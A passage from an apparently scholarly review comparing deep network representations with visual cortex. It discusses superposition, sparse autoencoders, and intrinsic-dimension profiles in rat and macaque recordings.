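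In simulations by Liu and colleagues, two systems that shared only some of their features could score higher than two systems with identical features, if the second pair was more compressed. Multiplying the score above by the fraction of features shared gives a rough estimate for systems that share only some features. Two systems that share half of their 1,000 features and have 300 dimensions each would score about 0.12, compared with 0.09 for the identical but more compressed pair. If a network's layers widen while the number of features stays about the same, RSA with a cortical area could therefore rise with depth only because later layers are less compressed.

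Sparse autoencoders can partly undo the effect, because their encoders are nonlinear. Longon and colleagues used the late-layer activations of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to predict fMRI responses in higher ventral areas. Replacing the units with autoencoder entries improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet-50 and by 3.5% for the transformer in one participant, with similar patterns in three others. Superposition in the networks would produce this improvement. But, as they acknowledge, an autoencoder could also help by constructing features that the network does not have. They compared only late layers, so their results can't show whether the gain changes with depth.

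Liu and colleagues found a similar gain between two pretrained vision models, DINO and CLIP, for most of the layers they tested. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they trained each autoencoder partly to reconstruct the other model's activations, then measured how well its entries predicted those activations. A nonlinear predictor trained for this task would probably beat a linear regression on the raw activations whether or not the models are in superposition. The theory also assumes that two systems pack their features differently. But Liu and colleagues note that some tuning, such as that of face-selective cells, is strikingly similar across individuals and species, which suggests that brains may give certain features their own neurons.

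### Dimension profiles in cortex

Intrinsic dimension can also be compared between networks and cortex without matching units. Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, tested whether it rises and then falls across rat visual cortex, as it does across the layers of image classifiers. They used recordings of 131 to 260 units in each of four visual areas, made while anaesthetised rats saw ten objects in 38 views each. They estimated dimension with the same nearest-neighbour method that Ansuini and colleagues used on networks. Dimension was lowest in V1, rose through LM to a peak in LI, and fell in LL, the area where objects are easiest to tell apart. This ranking was the same for every number of neurons they tried.

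The profile therefore resembles that of a classifier, but it covers only four areas, so the fall depends on a single point. Ansuini and colleagues attribute the early rise to the removal of irrelevant variation. The rat data also fit this explanation, because an earlier analysis of the same recordings found that single neurons carry less information about brightness and contrast in later areas.

Muratore and colleagues then measured what single units of VGG-16 encode, computing each property within the unit's receptive field. Information about brightness fell steadily with depth. Information about contrast peaked at the third convolutional layer and information about the main orientation at the fifth, and both then dropped below the level of an untrained network. Information about object identity emerged sharply in the late layers. Simple properties thus give way to complex ones with depth,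 which is a change in abstraction. This change could occur whether the number of unrelated features per unit rises, falls or stays the same.

A neuron tuned to one complex feature can look polysemantic. In both rats and monkeys, the share of neurons tuned to a single orientation falls from V1 to later areas, while the share tuned to several orientations rises. Counting orientations would make the later neurons seem more polysemantic, but researchers usually interpret a neuron with two preferred orientations as a corner detector, which makes it monosemantic for a more complex feature.

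Dimension also depends on the stimulus. Cowley, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, showed two anaesthetised macaques three films: moving stripes, a natural scene and random noise. They counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance in V1 activity. Stripes needed the fewest and noise the most. The first layer of a deep image classifier gave the same order. In deeper layers, dimension rose for the natural film and fell for stripes and noise.

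Dimension therefore rises or falls with depth in the same network, depending on the film. Both this count and the nearest-neighbour estimate stay the same under rotation, so a dimension profile can't show whether single neurons are polysemantic. Cowley and colleagues offer the network's pattern as a prediction for the ventral stream. The rat recordings can't test this prediction because the animals saw only objects. A test would need recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT while monkeys watch all three films.
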